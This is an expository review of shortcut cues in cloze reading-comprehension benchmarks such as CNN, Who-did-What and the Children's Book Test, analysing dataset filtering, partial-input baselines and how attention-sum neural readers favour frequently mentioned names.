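Pretrained language models, which are first trained on large amounts of general text and can then be trained further on a particular task, later scored well above the ceiling. Liu, Lee and colleagues (*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, 2021) trained 20 models on 100,000 of the CNN questions, about a quarter of the usual number. They also withheld the list of candidates, which makes the task harder. Among the larger pretrained models, BERT scored 82.5%, ALBERT 86.0% and RoBERTa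 86.8%. Even MnemonicReader, which lacks such pretraining, scored 79.5%.

RoBERTa's accuracy of 86.8% means it must be getting many of the supposedly unanswerable questions right. If a quarter of all questions belong to the two problem categories, it has to answer almost half of those correctly, even if it makes no mistakes elsewhere. If the true share is 18%, the low end of the interval, it still has to get about a quarter of them right.

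Models can do this without understanding something that people missed, because a question that can't be answered with confidence can still be answered correctly. When two or three names fit a gap equally well, guessing among them succeeds a third to half of the time. A model can improve on that by learning how CNN's editors write, such as whether a bullet point about a bombing usually names the city or the country. That habit would itself be a shortcut cue. Some of the 25 questions may also have been easier than Chen and colleagues thought.

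RoBERTa may have had another advantage because its pretraining data included a large set of news articles (*RoBERTa*, 2019). A model that has learned about an event elsewhere may be able to work out who an entity marker stands for.

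## Filtering easy questions out of Who-did-What

Onishi and colleagues built Who-did-What so that some of the shortcut cues in the CNN and Daily Mail questions would no longer work. They removed questions until four simple rules did about as well as guessing. A network that relies on one of those rules should score lower on the new test, so the filtering also provides a rough test of whether networks use them.

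### How the software makes a question

The software draws on Gigaword, a large archive of newswire stories.

1. The software takes the first sentence of an article, because it probably mentions people and events that other articles also cover. The sentence has to name at least two people.
2. It deletes one of them, together with the whole noun phrase around the name. "President Obama met yesterday with Apple founder Steve Jobs" becomes "President Obama met yesterday with X".
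3. It searches for another article, published within two weeks of the first, that contains the deleted name and at least one other person from the question. This article becomes the passage.
4. It rejects a passage if any sentence shares more than 78% of its words with the question, or repeats the five words directly before or after the gap.
5. The candidates are the people named in the passage, minus those the question already names. The software keeps only questions with two to five candidates.

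Step 2 would have removed the word "producer" from the Clarkson question, along with the match that gives away the answer. Step 5 gives every program the benefit of the exclusion rule that helped on CNN, so no program gains an advantage over the others by using it.

In one example from Onishi and colleagues, the question describes a ceremony at which "Chilean President Eduardo Frei will pass the mandate to X". The passage is about Britain's decision to let the former dictator Augusto Pinochet go home to Chile. The candidates are Pinochet, the British home secretary Jack Straw, and Ricardo Lagos, described in the passage as Chile's president-elect. A test-taker has to infer that an outgoing president hands power to the president-elect, so the answer is Lagos. In the printed lines, Pinochet comes first and is the only candidate mentioned twice, so picking the first or most frequent candidate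 gives the wrong answer. But the names are real, so anyone who remembers who followed Frei can answer without the passage.

### Baseline suppression

Many of the questions were still easy at this stage. Onishi (2020) explains in his thesis, *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension*, that machine-learning systems easily learned simple techniques from such questions, so the questions were unsuitable for teaching or testing deeper reading. The team therefore chose four rules to suppress. Two of them use only the passage and pick the person it mentions first or most often. The n-gram rule picks the name to which a language model assigns the highest probability in the gap, and the unigram rule picks the most common surname in the news archive.

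| Rule | Correct before filtering (%) | Correct after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First person in the passage | 60 | 32 |
| Most frequent person | 61 | 33 |
| n-gram | 53 | 33 |
| Unigram | 43 | 32 |
| Random guess | 32 | 32 |

Onishi and colleagues aimed to reduce a rule's score to chance while keeping as many questions as possible. If they had deleted every question the rule answers correctly, its score would have fallen to zero, and a program could then have safely eliminated whichever candidate the rule picks.

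They sorted the questions into groups according to which of the four rules answer them. A group's label *C* is a row of four digits, with 1 for each rule that succeeds and 0 for each that fails, which makes 16 groups. *T*(*C*) is the set of questions in a group, and α(*C*) is the share of them to keep, between 0 and 1. The software chooses the shares that maximise the number of questions kept,

*N* = Σ<sub>C</sub> α(*C*) |*T*(*C*)|,

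on the condition that each rule *i* answers at most a share *k* of them:

Σ<sub>C: C<sub>i</sub> = 1</sub> α(*C*) |*T*(*C*)| / *N* ≤ *k*.

They set *k* to the accuracy of random guessing. The software randomly picks which questions to remove from each group. The filter removed 49.9% of all questions.

Only steps 2 and 4 restrict word matching; the filter does not target it. One matching rule puts each candidate into the gap and chooses the one that makes the question most similar, by shared words, to some sentence of the passage. This rule still answers 47% of the filtered test questions correctly. Combining two word-matching rules from the MCTest project raises this to 51%, close to the Attentive Reader's 53%.

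### A small case, and a cue the filter may create

Suppose there are 200 questions with three candidates each, and questions must be removed until each of two rules answers at most one third of the remaining questions correctly. Both rules answer 100 of the 200 correctly, only the first answers another 30 correctly, only the second answers a different 30 correctly, and neither answers the other 40 correctly.

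| Which rules are right | Questions before | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 5 |
| Only the first | 30 | 30 |
| Only the second | 30 | 30 |
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 105 |

Each rule now answers 35 of 105 questions correctly, or one third. Nearly all the removed questions were ones that both rules answered correctly, because removing one of those lowers both scores.

The real filter must have had a similar effect. The first-person rule correctly answered 60 of every 100 original questions. About 50 questions remain after filtering, and the rule correctly answers 32% of them, or 16, so it had correctly answered about 44 of the 50 that were removed. The same calculation gives about 44 for the most-frequent rule. Two sets of 44 among 50 questions must overlap in at least 38, so both rules were right on roughly three quarters or more of the removed questions.

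This filtering may create a new cue by making the candidate that both rules pick more likely to be wrong. In the small case, suppose the two rules pick the same wrong candidate in half of the 40 questions that neither answers correctly. Before filtering, they agree on 120 questions and are right on 100 of them. Afterwards they agree on 25 and are right on only 5, or 20%, which is well below chance. A program could avoid the shared pick and guess between the other two candidates, which gives 10 correct answers on average. Where the rules disagree, it could follow the first rule and get 30 more. It would then answer 40 of the 105 questions correctly, or 38%, without reading anything. If the two rules always make the same mistake when both are wrong, the figure rises to 48%.

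So even when each rule alone scores at chance, the combination can predict the answer. The limit also applies only to a rule's total score. A rule could score below chance on questions with two candidates and above chance on those with five, and a program can count the candidates and use that difference.

This is an inference from how the filter works, and Onishi and colleagues report only each rule's total. It would be easy to check by taking the test questions where the first person named in the passage is also the most frequent, and counting how often that person is the answer.

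Reversed cues have misled researchers elsewhere. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines a benchmark of questions about images, designed to have different answer patterns in its training and test sets. The test patterns were roughly the inverse of the training patterns, and many published methods exploited that.

Indirect evidence on whether networks learned reversed cues from Who-did-What is mixed. Onishi and colleagues also made a "relaxed" training set with milder filtering. A network that learned reversed cues should do better with the strict training set, which has the same filtering as the test questions. All four networks they tried instead did one to three points better with the relaxed set, but that set is 46% larger, which could hide a small benefit from strict filtering. When Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*,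 made the questions uninformative, their network scored 52.2% with strict training and 50.6% with relaxed training. The higher score with strict training is consistent with a leftover cue in the passage, though they suspect that the network had memorised facts about particular people.

In *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (Wang, Onishi and colleagues, 2016), the same research group gave its networks four extra features for each word. Two were the word's frequency and the position of its first occurrence, which two of the suppressed rules also rely on. The Stanford Reader's score rose from 64.5% to 69.2%, but the whole gain may come from the other two features, which compare the passage with the question. Dhingra and colleagues gained 3.2 points on the strict version just by marking which passage words also occur in the question.

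### What happened to the networks' scores

Four networks all did worse on Who-did-What than on CNN. The last column of the table shows the drop after each score is rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The rescaling corrects for guessing, which succeeds about 4% of the time on CNN and 32% on Who-did-What.

| Network | CNN (%) | Who-did-What (%) | Drop in points | Drop corrected for guessing |
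|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive Reader | 63 | 53 | 10 | 31 |
| Stanford Reader | 73 | 64 | 9 | 25 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 70 | 57 | 13 | 32 |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 74 | 57 | 17 | 36 |

The Attention Sum and Gated-Attention Readers add up their attention over all mentions of a candidate, which favours frequent names. Onishi and colleagues suggest that suppressing the most-frequent rule therefore hurts these two networks more than the other two.

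The pattern is less clear after the correction for guessing, because the Attentive Reader then loses almost as much as the Attention Sum Reader. A bigger problem with the comparison is that all four networks had entity markers in place of names on CNN, but on Who-did-What, Onishi and colleagues used markers only for the Attentive and Stanford Readers. The other two networks, which had the larger raw drops, therefore lost the markers as well as the frequency cue.

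Wang and colleagues found that the Stanford Reader scored 64.5% on Who-did-What with markers but only 45.8% with names. With names, its drop from CNN would have been about 27 points, the largest of the four. They point out that markers give the network far fewer labels to learn and show where the candidates are and which mentions refer to the same person.

A later version of the Gated-Attention Reader provides a better check on whether adding up attention makes a network especially vulnerable to the filter. It still adds up attention over all mentions, and it still reads Who-did-What with the names left in. With the same word-vector setting on both tests, it scored 77.8% on CNN and 68.0% on Who-did-What. This drop of 9.8 points is about the same as the Stanford Reader's drop with markers, which suggests that adding up attention does not make a network especially vulnerable.

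The changes between the two versions suggest that the earlier one's low score may have had more to do with rare words than with frequent names. Dhingra and colleagues started the later network with word vectors trained on about six billion words of other text, let it match each passage word to the relevant part of the question, and had it also read words letter by letter. When they replaced the outside vectors with ones trained only on Who-did-What, the score fell from 68.0% to 62.5%. Who-did-What has a vocabulary of more than 300,000 words, compared with about 118,000 for CNN, but only a third as many training questions as CNN, so a network that has to learn about names from this text alone sees many of them very rarely.

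Other differences between the tests could lower the scores of all four networks. Who-did-What questions come from a different article instead of a summary, so they share less wording with the passage. The passages are less than half as long, but that should make the questions easier, if anything. A cleaner experiment would train and test the same networks on Who-did-What before and after filtering, with everything else unchanged. Onishi and colleagues report before-and-after scores for their four rules but not for the networks, so their results can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the new kind of question.

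### Human scores and unanswerable questions

Two people answered a sample of 100 filtered questions and got 84 right. Onishi and colleagues compare this with 75% for CNN and conclude that Who-did-What leaves a larger gap between people and machines. But the CNN figure is Chen and colleagues' estimate of how many questions are answerable, not a test score. The 84% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 90%.

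*Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017) provides a more comparable measurement. Sugawara, Kido and colleagues had annotators examine 100 questions from each of six datasets, with the correct answers in view, and mark a question as "nonsense" if the passage did not make it answerable. They marked 27 of the Who-did-What questions, the most of any dataset. Chen and colleagues' figure for CNN was 25. The two groups may have used different criteria, and Sugawara and colleagues mention disagreements about what counts as nonsense, but these numbers give no reason to think that Who-did-What is cleaner than CNN.

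The 27% also fits the human score of 84%. Out of 100 questions, someone who answers 73 correctly and guesses on the other 27 would get about nine of those right, for a total of 82. So the human score may include a fair number of lucky guesses. Onishi and colleagues attribute most of the human errors to faults in the software that finds names and parses sentences.

The questions that do make sense seem to require more inference than those in most other datasets. The annotators also recorded which of 13 skills each question needs, such as working out what "he" refers to or drawing on general knowledge. Who-did-What questions needed 2.43 skills on average, compared with 1.28 for SQuAD, whose questions online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Leaving out the nonsense questions, which count as needing none, raises the averages to 3.3 and 1.3. Sugawara and colleagues attribute the difference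 to the use of two separate articles, which reduces the overlap in wording. However, the annotators judged what it takes to justify the correct answer, and picking it from three or four names may take much less.

### How filtering changes the mix of questions

Filtering may have raised the share of unanswerable questions. In the small case above, suppose 20 of the 200 questions are faulty and neither rule gets any of them right. The filter keeps all 20 but removes 95 good questions, so the faulty share rises from 10% to 19%. The actual increase would be smaller, because the rules would get some faulty questions right by luck and the filter would remove some of those. Its size is unknown without a hand check of the unfiltered questions.

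*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of shift in two natural language inference datasets. Its filter uses a trained model instead of fixed rules, training many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations and removing the examples that most of them get right. Five people had labelled each example in the two datasets, and they agreed less often on the examples the filter kept than on those it removed first. Agreement was lower when the filter used a stronger model. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

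They also compared 18 models on the filtered data and found that the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Almost every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained network as that model. Who-did-What has a gentler filter, which keeps the accuracy of four weak rules at chance instead of removing every question a strong model can answer. But its ranking of networks could also depend on which rules Onishi and colleagues chose to suppress.

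Bowman and Dahl (2021) also object, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, that such filters can stop a test from measuring skills the task requires, just because existing systems already have them. In Who-did-What, the filter mostly removed questions whose answer is the person the passage mentions first and most often. Those are reasonable questions to ask about a news story, and they made up a large part of the original collection. A network's score on the filtered test therefore probably understates how well it would do on unfiltered questions made in the same way.

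## Testing models with the question or the passage removed

Filtering only removes cues that somebody has already thought of. Kaushik and Lipton used a more general check that doesn't require guessing the cues in advance. They removed the question or the passage, trained a network on what was left and counted how many answers it still got right. If such a network, called a partial-input baseline, does well, the remaining part contains a cue.

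### How Kaushik and Lipton removed part of the input

The networks need both a question and a passage as input, so Kaushik and Lipton replaced the unwanted part with uninformative material instead of deleting it. This left each network's design unchanged.

In the passage-only version, each passage keeps its correct answer but gets a random question. The article about the BBC producer might come with a question about a plane crash, but the correct answer would still be Tymon. In the question-only version, each question keeps its correct answer, and random words replace the passage. The networks answer by choosing a word from the passage, so the software scatters the candidate answers among the random words.

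Kaushik and Lipton trained a separate network on each version. Testing an ordinary network on altered questions would be easier, but the result would be hard to interpret. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* points out that such a network might change its answers just because the input looks unlike anything in its training.

The table gives scores, in percent, for the Gated-Attention Reader, which was close to the best network on several cloze tests. For comparison, it also gives scores for random guessing and for always picking the most frequent candidate.

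| Test | Random guess | Most frequent | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4 | 33.2 | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What, strict training | 32 | 33 | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Who-did-What, relaxed training | 32 | 33 | 69.1 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 10 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | 10 | 28.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |

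On CNN and the Children's Book Test, the passage-only network scores five to nine points more than simple counting, so counting could explain most of its success. On Who-did-What, where the filter had reduced counting to chance, the network scores 18 or 19 points more than counting. With strict training, it even scores slightly higher than the word-matching rules that Onishi and colleagues tried, although those rules use the real question.

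The question-only score of 25.6% on CNN is harder to explain. If the software reshuffles the entity markers, the question gives no clue to which marker is the answer, except that it is probably not one already in the question, so a network should score about 4%. The scrambled passages may have kept the number of times each candidate occurs, so the network could still count. Or the marker numbers may not have been reshuffled and carried some information. Kaushik and Lipton don't discuss the cause. If the scrambled passages did keep the counts, the question-only scores on the other tests are also somewhat too high.

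On the Children's Book Test, the question alone is worth more than the passage alone. The question-only score of 50.6% for names is higher than 16 of the 19 results that Hill and colleagues had listed. The three exceptions are their best window network, people with the passage and people without it. Still, adding the passage raises the network's score on names by 24.3 points. (The paper's table gives the gap as 17.5, which doesn't match the scores next to it.)

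### Why CNN looked well built

The full network beats the better of its question-only and passage-only versions by 39.5 points on CNN, compared with 14.8 on Who-did-What with strict training and 16.7 on the noun questions in the Children's Book Test. Kaushik and Lipton concluded that CNN seemed the "most carefully designed" of the cloze tests they examined. Two years earlier, Chen and colleagues had said that the CNN questions were easier than people had realised.

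Both findings can be true because the two methods detect different faults. Removing the question or the passage tests whether the remaining part is enough to find the answer. But the strongest known cue on CNN is a match between the two. The word-distance rule, which scores 50.9%, compares them and so cannot work if either is missing. A partial-input baseline therefore does badly on such questions, even when the matching is easy.

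The classifier that Chen and colleagues built scored 67.9% on CNN without any information about what words mean. The passage-only network scored 38.3% and the full network 77.8%, so the classifier covers about three quarters of the gap between them. Most of what the network gains from having the question as well as the passage could therefore come from counting and matching words.

Each CNN article comes with several questions, often with different answers, which also lowers the passage-only score. A network without the real question has no basis for changing its answer from one question to the next. This would be true even if every question repeated a sentence of the article word for word.

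Hand inspection, by contrast, can miss patterns that span many questions. Chen and colleagues compared 100 questions with their passages and found that 54 needed only a matching phrase or one paraphrased sentence. Someone reading questions one at a time can easily see such a match, but can't see that the most frequent name is the right answer in a third of several thousand cases. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) likewise note in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that artifacts in general show up only across a whole dataset.

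### A low score does not clear a dataset

Feng and colleagues built an extreme case to show what partial-input baselines miss. They used natural language inference, where the label says whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They gave each premise the code letter A, C or E and each hypothesis B, D or F, so that the two letters together determine the correct label.

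| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Supports | Neither | Contradicts |
| Premise has C | Contradicts | Supports | Neither |
| Premise has E | Neither | Contradicts | Supports |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so if the dataset consists of just these nine pairs, a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis can do no better than chance. A model given both can memorise the table and get every answer right without understanding any language.

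They found a milder case in SNLI, a real dataset for the same task. A model trained on the hypotheses alone scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the questions that had looked hard. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera", and the model correctly answered that the premise contradicts the hypothesis. Similar training examples had children smiling at a camera, so "camera" and "crying" together predict the label, although "camera" alone gives no reason to think that nobody is crying.

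Similarly, the word "producer" in the Clarkson question helps only a program that has both the bullet point and the article.

Feng and colleagues also criticise the use of partial-input baselines to approve SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually carefully designed. Their network had an F1 score of 79.1 with the full input, 4.0 with only the question and 14.8 with only the passage. These scores rule out a strong cue in either part that the network could learn, but they don't show whether matching words between the question and the passage is enough to find the answer.

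### Memorised people in Who-did-What

Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their networks memorised facts about particular people in Who-did-What, which keeps names in the text. They see this as a good reason to anonymise names, as CNN does.

In one example question from Onishi and colleagues, the manager of the football club Tottenham will allow "XXX to leave if the Bulgaria striker makes it clear he is unhappy". The candidates are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. A network that has learned from other articles that Berbatov is a Bulgarian striker can answer from memory, without the passage.

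Memory is a less obvious explanation for the passage-only score, because a random question contains no useful description to match with a name. The network could still have learned which people tend to be answers, such as presidents, who often appear in the first sentence of a news story. It could also have learned to avoid the person mentioned first and most often, because filtering may have made that person less likely to be the answer.

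The question-only score rose from 41.8% to 50.0% with the larger relaxed training set, which offers more to memorise, as the memory explanation predicts. The passage-only score fell slightly, which fits the inverse cue better. But Kaushik and Lipton give only one score for each condition, so this small drop may come from chance differences between training runs.

A direct test would replace the names with entity markers and train the passage-only network again. Facts about Berbatov would then be useless, but the order and number of mentions would stay the same. If the score remained near 52%, memory could not be the main explanation.

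### Is the last sentence of a story enough?

Kaushik and Lipton also shortened the passages of the Children's Book Test from 20 sentences to just the one before the question. They report that that sentence is enough for "comparably accurate prediction". For this experiment they used a different network, a key-value memory network, which stores the passage sentence by sentence and compares each sentence with the question.

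| Missing word | All 20 sentences (%) | Last sentence only (%) | Most frequent candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 22.6 | 22.8 | 33.5 |
| Common nouns | 31.6 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| Verbs | 48.8 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Prepositions | 34.1 | 37.9 | 27.5 |

For names, the network scores almost the same with 20 sentences as with one, but both scores are about 11 points below that of a program that counts names in the passage. The near-equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the other 19 sentences aren't useful, since the network may be failing to use them. For common nouns, where the network does slightly better than counting, shortening the passage lowers its score by 6.8 points.

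Hill and colleagues had already found that memory networks work badly when they store whole sentences. Their sentence-based network scored 31.8% on names, compared with 66.6% for their best window network. They also tested a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and adding the passage to the question raised its score on names only from 40.8% to 41.8%. They took this as a sign that the network was bad at using the passage. Kaushik and Lipton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar result, but results from stronger networks support Hill and colleagues' interpretation. The Gated-Attention Reader gains 24.3 points on names from the passage, and people gain about 30.

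The shorter passage can leave out information needed to answer the question. The last sentence before the sample question about Mr. Baxter and Mr. Cropper is "Esther felt relieved." It mentions neither man, so a test-taker who sees only that sentence cannot tell which of them had exaggerated.

Many questions may still need only a few of the 20 sentences. Testing this would require training a strong network, such as the Gated-Attention Reader, on passages of different lengths. Kaushik and Lipton limit the claim to "some models" in their discussion. They also recommend that researchers measure how much of a passage their models need, and this broader recommendation doesn't depend on the claim.

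### What a high partial score says about the full model

A high partial score shows that a cue exists, but it doesn't show that a network trained on the full input relies on that cue. The partial-input baseline is a different network that had nothing else to learn from. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* compares this to training a person, who can only learn to cheat when the relevant context is missing but might learn to do the task properly when given everything.

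*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* examines models trained on the full input by swapping part of it. It replaces the passage with a random one and counts how often the model's answer changes. On a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, all 12 models changed their answer at least 97% of the time, even though models trained on only part of the input did well on this dataset. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the full-input models changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases.

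So the reading models used the passage, but they might still have been matching words. A random passage rarely shares many words with the question, so a word-matching rule would also detect the swap. The paper warns that a model relying on word overlap could pass almost perfectly.

Whether a model relies on a cue may also depend on whether its training data contained that cue. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied tests in which a language model reads the log of a failed computer agent and must name the step that went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, a fault in how the logs were produced made the agent's written reasoning stop right after the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was correct 310 times.

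GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% without training on these logs, while smaller models that Xu and Gao trained on them scored almost 100%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, so that the reasoning no longer stopped at the error. The trained models lost 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and another untrained model lost at most nine.

The networks that Kaushik and Lipton tested had also trained on questions from the benchmark, so they could have learned its cues. But the cue in the logs was almost perfect, whereas the most frequent name is the correct answer only a third of the time on CNN. A network would gain much less from relying on name frequency alone.

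Xu and Gao also recommend checking how a model does on the questions that the partial-input baseline gets wrong. Kaushik and Lipton report only total scores, but these are enough to calculate a minimum for *G*, the share of questions that only the full-input model gets right. If *L* is the share that only the baseline gets right, the model's score minus the baseline's is *G* − *L*. Since *L* can't be negative, *G* is at least as large as that difference.

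On CNN, the passage-only network is wrong on 61.7% of the questions, and the full network leads by 39.5 points, so the full network must answer at least 64% of those questions correctly. On Who-did-What with strict training, the same calculation (14.8 / 47.8) gives a minimum of 31%, about what random guessing achieves on the whole test. The actual figure could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

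### When a partial input is enough for a good guess

A test-taker can also do well with part of the input by using the skills that the test is meant to measure. On the Children's Book Test, people who saw only the question, a sentence they could understand, and ten candidates chose the right name 52% of the time. The question-only network scored about the same, at 50.6%. It may have relied on shortcuts rather than understanding, but the score alone doesn't show whether it did.

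Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 recent language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions, and all of them beat chance. Some models wrote out their reasoning first, which often included an attempt to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, a school science test, these reconstructions had the same meaning as the real question in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly, and in 9% of the cases where it didn't.

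The written reasoning also included shallow tricks, such as picking the number that looked "messiest". Balepur and colleagues treat the reasoning as tentative evidence, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Even so, their results are a reason to examine how a model succeeds before blaming the dataset.

A pretrained language model may also answer a question correctly because the answer appeared in its pretraining data. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, try to separate such knowledge from patterns in the benchmark. They give a language model only the text of questions about images and videos. They score it first without further training, then train it on four fifths of the test questions and score it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question has been scored. The improvement over the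 first score comes from patterns that the questions share.

On VSI-Bench, which uses templates to generate questions about rooms and objects in videos, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. On MMMU, which requires specialist knowledge, it fell from 34.2 to 33.6, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without images comes mostly from learned patterns on VSI-Bench and mostly from prior knowledge on MMMU. An ordinary partial-input score would not distinguish these two causes. Brown and colleagues also compare any filtering with removing the same number of questions at random, a control that would have been useful for Who-did-What.

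The method of removing the passage also affects these models' results. *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about epidemiology articles, compares giving models a wrong article with giving them none. On two of its question sets, a wrong article reduced accuracy to almost zero, lower than with no article, and 82% to 100% of the answers were empty. Such a low score mostly reflects models declining to answer, so it is a poor measure of how many answers they could have guessed from the question. Kaushik and Lipton's cloze networks don't have this problem because they had trained on scrambled passages and always had to choose a candidate.

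## How the neural readers pick an answer

The formulas that the networks use to choose an answer show which cues a design favours, which adds to the evidence from the score comparisons so far. Most of these networks in effect add up the attention that a candidate receives over all its mentions in the passage. This gives frequently mentioned names an advantage, although training can reduce it.

### From words to attention

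The Attentive, Stanford, Attention Sum and Gated-Attention Readers share the same basic steps.

1. The network replaces every word with a vector, whose numbers it adjusts during training.
2. It reads the passage word by word, both forwards and backwards, and produces a new vector **h**<sub>t</sub> for each position *t*. This vector reflects the surrounding words as well as the word at *t*.
3. It reads the question in the same way and reduces it to a single vector **q**.
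4. It compares **q** with every **h**<sub>t</sub>, which gives each position a match score *m*<sub>t</sub>.
5. It converts the match scores into attention weights α<sub>t</sub>, which sum to one:

α<sub>t</sub> = exp(*m*<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*m*<sub>j</sub>)

Because of the exponential, a position whose match score is one point higher gets about 2.7 times as much attention.

The networks compute the match score *m*<sub>t</sub> differently. The Attention Sum Reader uses the dot product **h**<sub>t</sub> · **q**, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The Stanford Reader puts a matrix *W* of learned numbers between the vectors, *m*<sub>t</sub> = **q** · *W***h**<sub>t</sub>, so it can learn to match one feature of the question with a different feature of the passage. The Attentive Reader passes both vectors through a small extra layer, *m*<sub>t</sub>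 = **w** · tanh(*W*<sub>1</sub>**h**<sub>t</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub>**q**).

### Blending and pointing

Wang and colleagues divide the networks into two families according to what they do with the attention weights. "Aggregation readers", such as the Attentive and Stanford Readers, blend all the positions into one vector:

**o** = Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub>**h**<sub>t</sub>

The network also learns a vector **e**(*a*) for each candidate *a*, and the Stanford Reader chooses the candidate with the highest **e**(*a*) · **o**. The Attentive Reader first combines **o** with the question in another layer and then scores every word in its vocabulary, including words that aren't candidates. Chen and colleagues removed that layer without losing accuracy. They believe it is enough for the network to learn to "return the entity to which it maximally gives attention".

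"Explicit-reference readers", such as the Attention Sum and Gated-Attention Readers, don't blend anything. They look up the positions *R*(*a*) where a candidate occurs and add up the attention there:

score(*a*) = Σ<sub>t ∈ R(a)</sub> α<sub>t</sub>

The network needs no learned vector for each possible answer, but it can only choose words that occur in the passage.

*Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* uses an example to argue for pointing. The passage says that people saw a UFO in January and again in March, and the question asks for the month of a sighting. Both months should get equal attention. A network that blends them gets a vector halfway between January and March, and the closest word may be February, whereas a network that points can only choose January or March.

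The Gated-Attention Reader ends with the same sum but processes the passage in several layers. In each layer, the network builds a separate summary of the question for each passage word, giving most weight to the question words that best match that word. It then multiplies this summary with the word's vector entry by entry and passes the result to the next layer. In Dhingra and colleagues' tests on Who-did-What with strict training, the model scored 65.6% with two layers, 68.0% with three and 68.2% with four. Adding the vectors instead of multiplying them lowered the three-layer score to 64.5%.

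They also printed the attention weights for some questions. In one question, President Obama will push for higher "financial regulatory standards" at a summit in London, "XXX said Thursday". The passage begins with the Japanese prime minister, Taro Aso, who "said Friday". Later it reports that the US treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, said Obama would discuss such standards. For Geithner's name, the network's first layer gives high weight to "financial regulatory standards" and its second to "US president". Aso matches only one of these clues, so the network chooses Geithner, even though the words next to Aso's name fit the gap well.

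Dhingra and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers combine separate pieces of information. But the phrase "financial regulatory standards" appears word for word in the sentence about Geithner, so combining clues this way may still be a form of word matching, though it goes beyond matching the nearest words.

### Six weak matches against one strong match

Suppose a passage mentions ent1 six times, each time in a sentence that has little to do with the question, and ent2 once, in a sentence that fits the question well. For simplicity, assume all the attention goes to these seven mentions.

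| Candidate | Mentions | Match score of each mention | Attention per mention | Total attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ent1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.57 |
| ent2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The mention of ent2 gets about 4.5 times as much attention as any single mention of ent1. A network that chose the candidate whose single mention got the most attention would pick ent2, but one that adds up the attention across each candidate's mentions picks ent1.

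If all *n* mentions of a candidate have the same match score *m*, their total attention is proportional to

*n* exp(*m*) = exp(*m* + ln *n*).

So *n* mentions have the same effect as adding ln *n* to the match score of a single mention. Six mentions add 1.79 points, which is more than ent2's 1.5-point lead.

The advantage of frequent names is limited, because a network can learn to spread its match scores further apart. If training doubled both scores in the example, ent2 would lead by 3 points and win with 77% of the attention. But training on the CNN questions puts little pressure on a network to cancel out the advantage, since the most frequent name is the answer a third of the time. When Hill and colleagues made their window network use only each candidate's best mention, its accuracy fell by almost five percentage points.

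Adding over mentions can also combine information from different parts of a text. In his thesis, Onishi tested a related method on WikiHop, whose questions often require several paragraphs of Wikipedia. For example, one question is which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in, where one paragraph places the gardens in Mumbai and another places Mumbai in India. His network runs BERT on each paragraph separately, then adds up the vectors at all mentions of a candidate. It scored 77.4%, compared with 69.4% for a version that scored each paragraph on its own.

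Onishi concludes that the sum helps the network use context beyond a single paragraph. Some of the eight points could also come from frequency, because a candidate that occurs in many paragraphs contributes more vectors to the sum. He could have checked this by averaging the vectors instead of adding them, which would keep the combined information but remove most of the effect of the count.

### Rare answers and the word "film"

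The Attention Sum Reader's accuracy falls as the correct answer becomes rarer in the article. This could be because the model adds up attention across each word's occurrences, but it could also be because the article gives less information about rare answers.

One of the network's mistakes shows more directly how frequency could mislead it. In a CNN question printed in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, the network chose an entity that occurs seven times in the article, six of them with the word "film". The correct answer occurs three times, only once with "film". The paper suggests that the word "film" probably misled the network.

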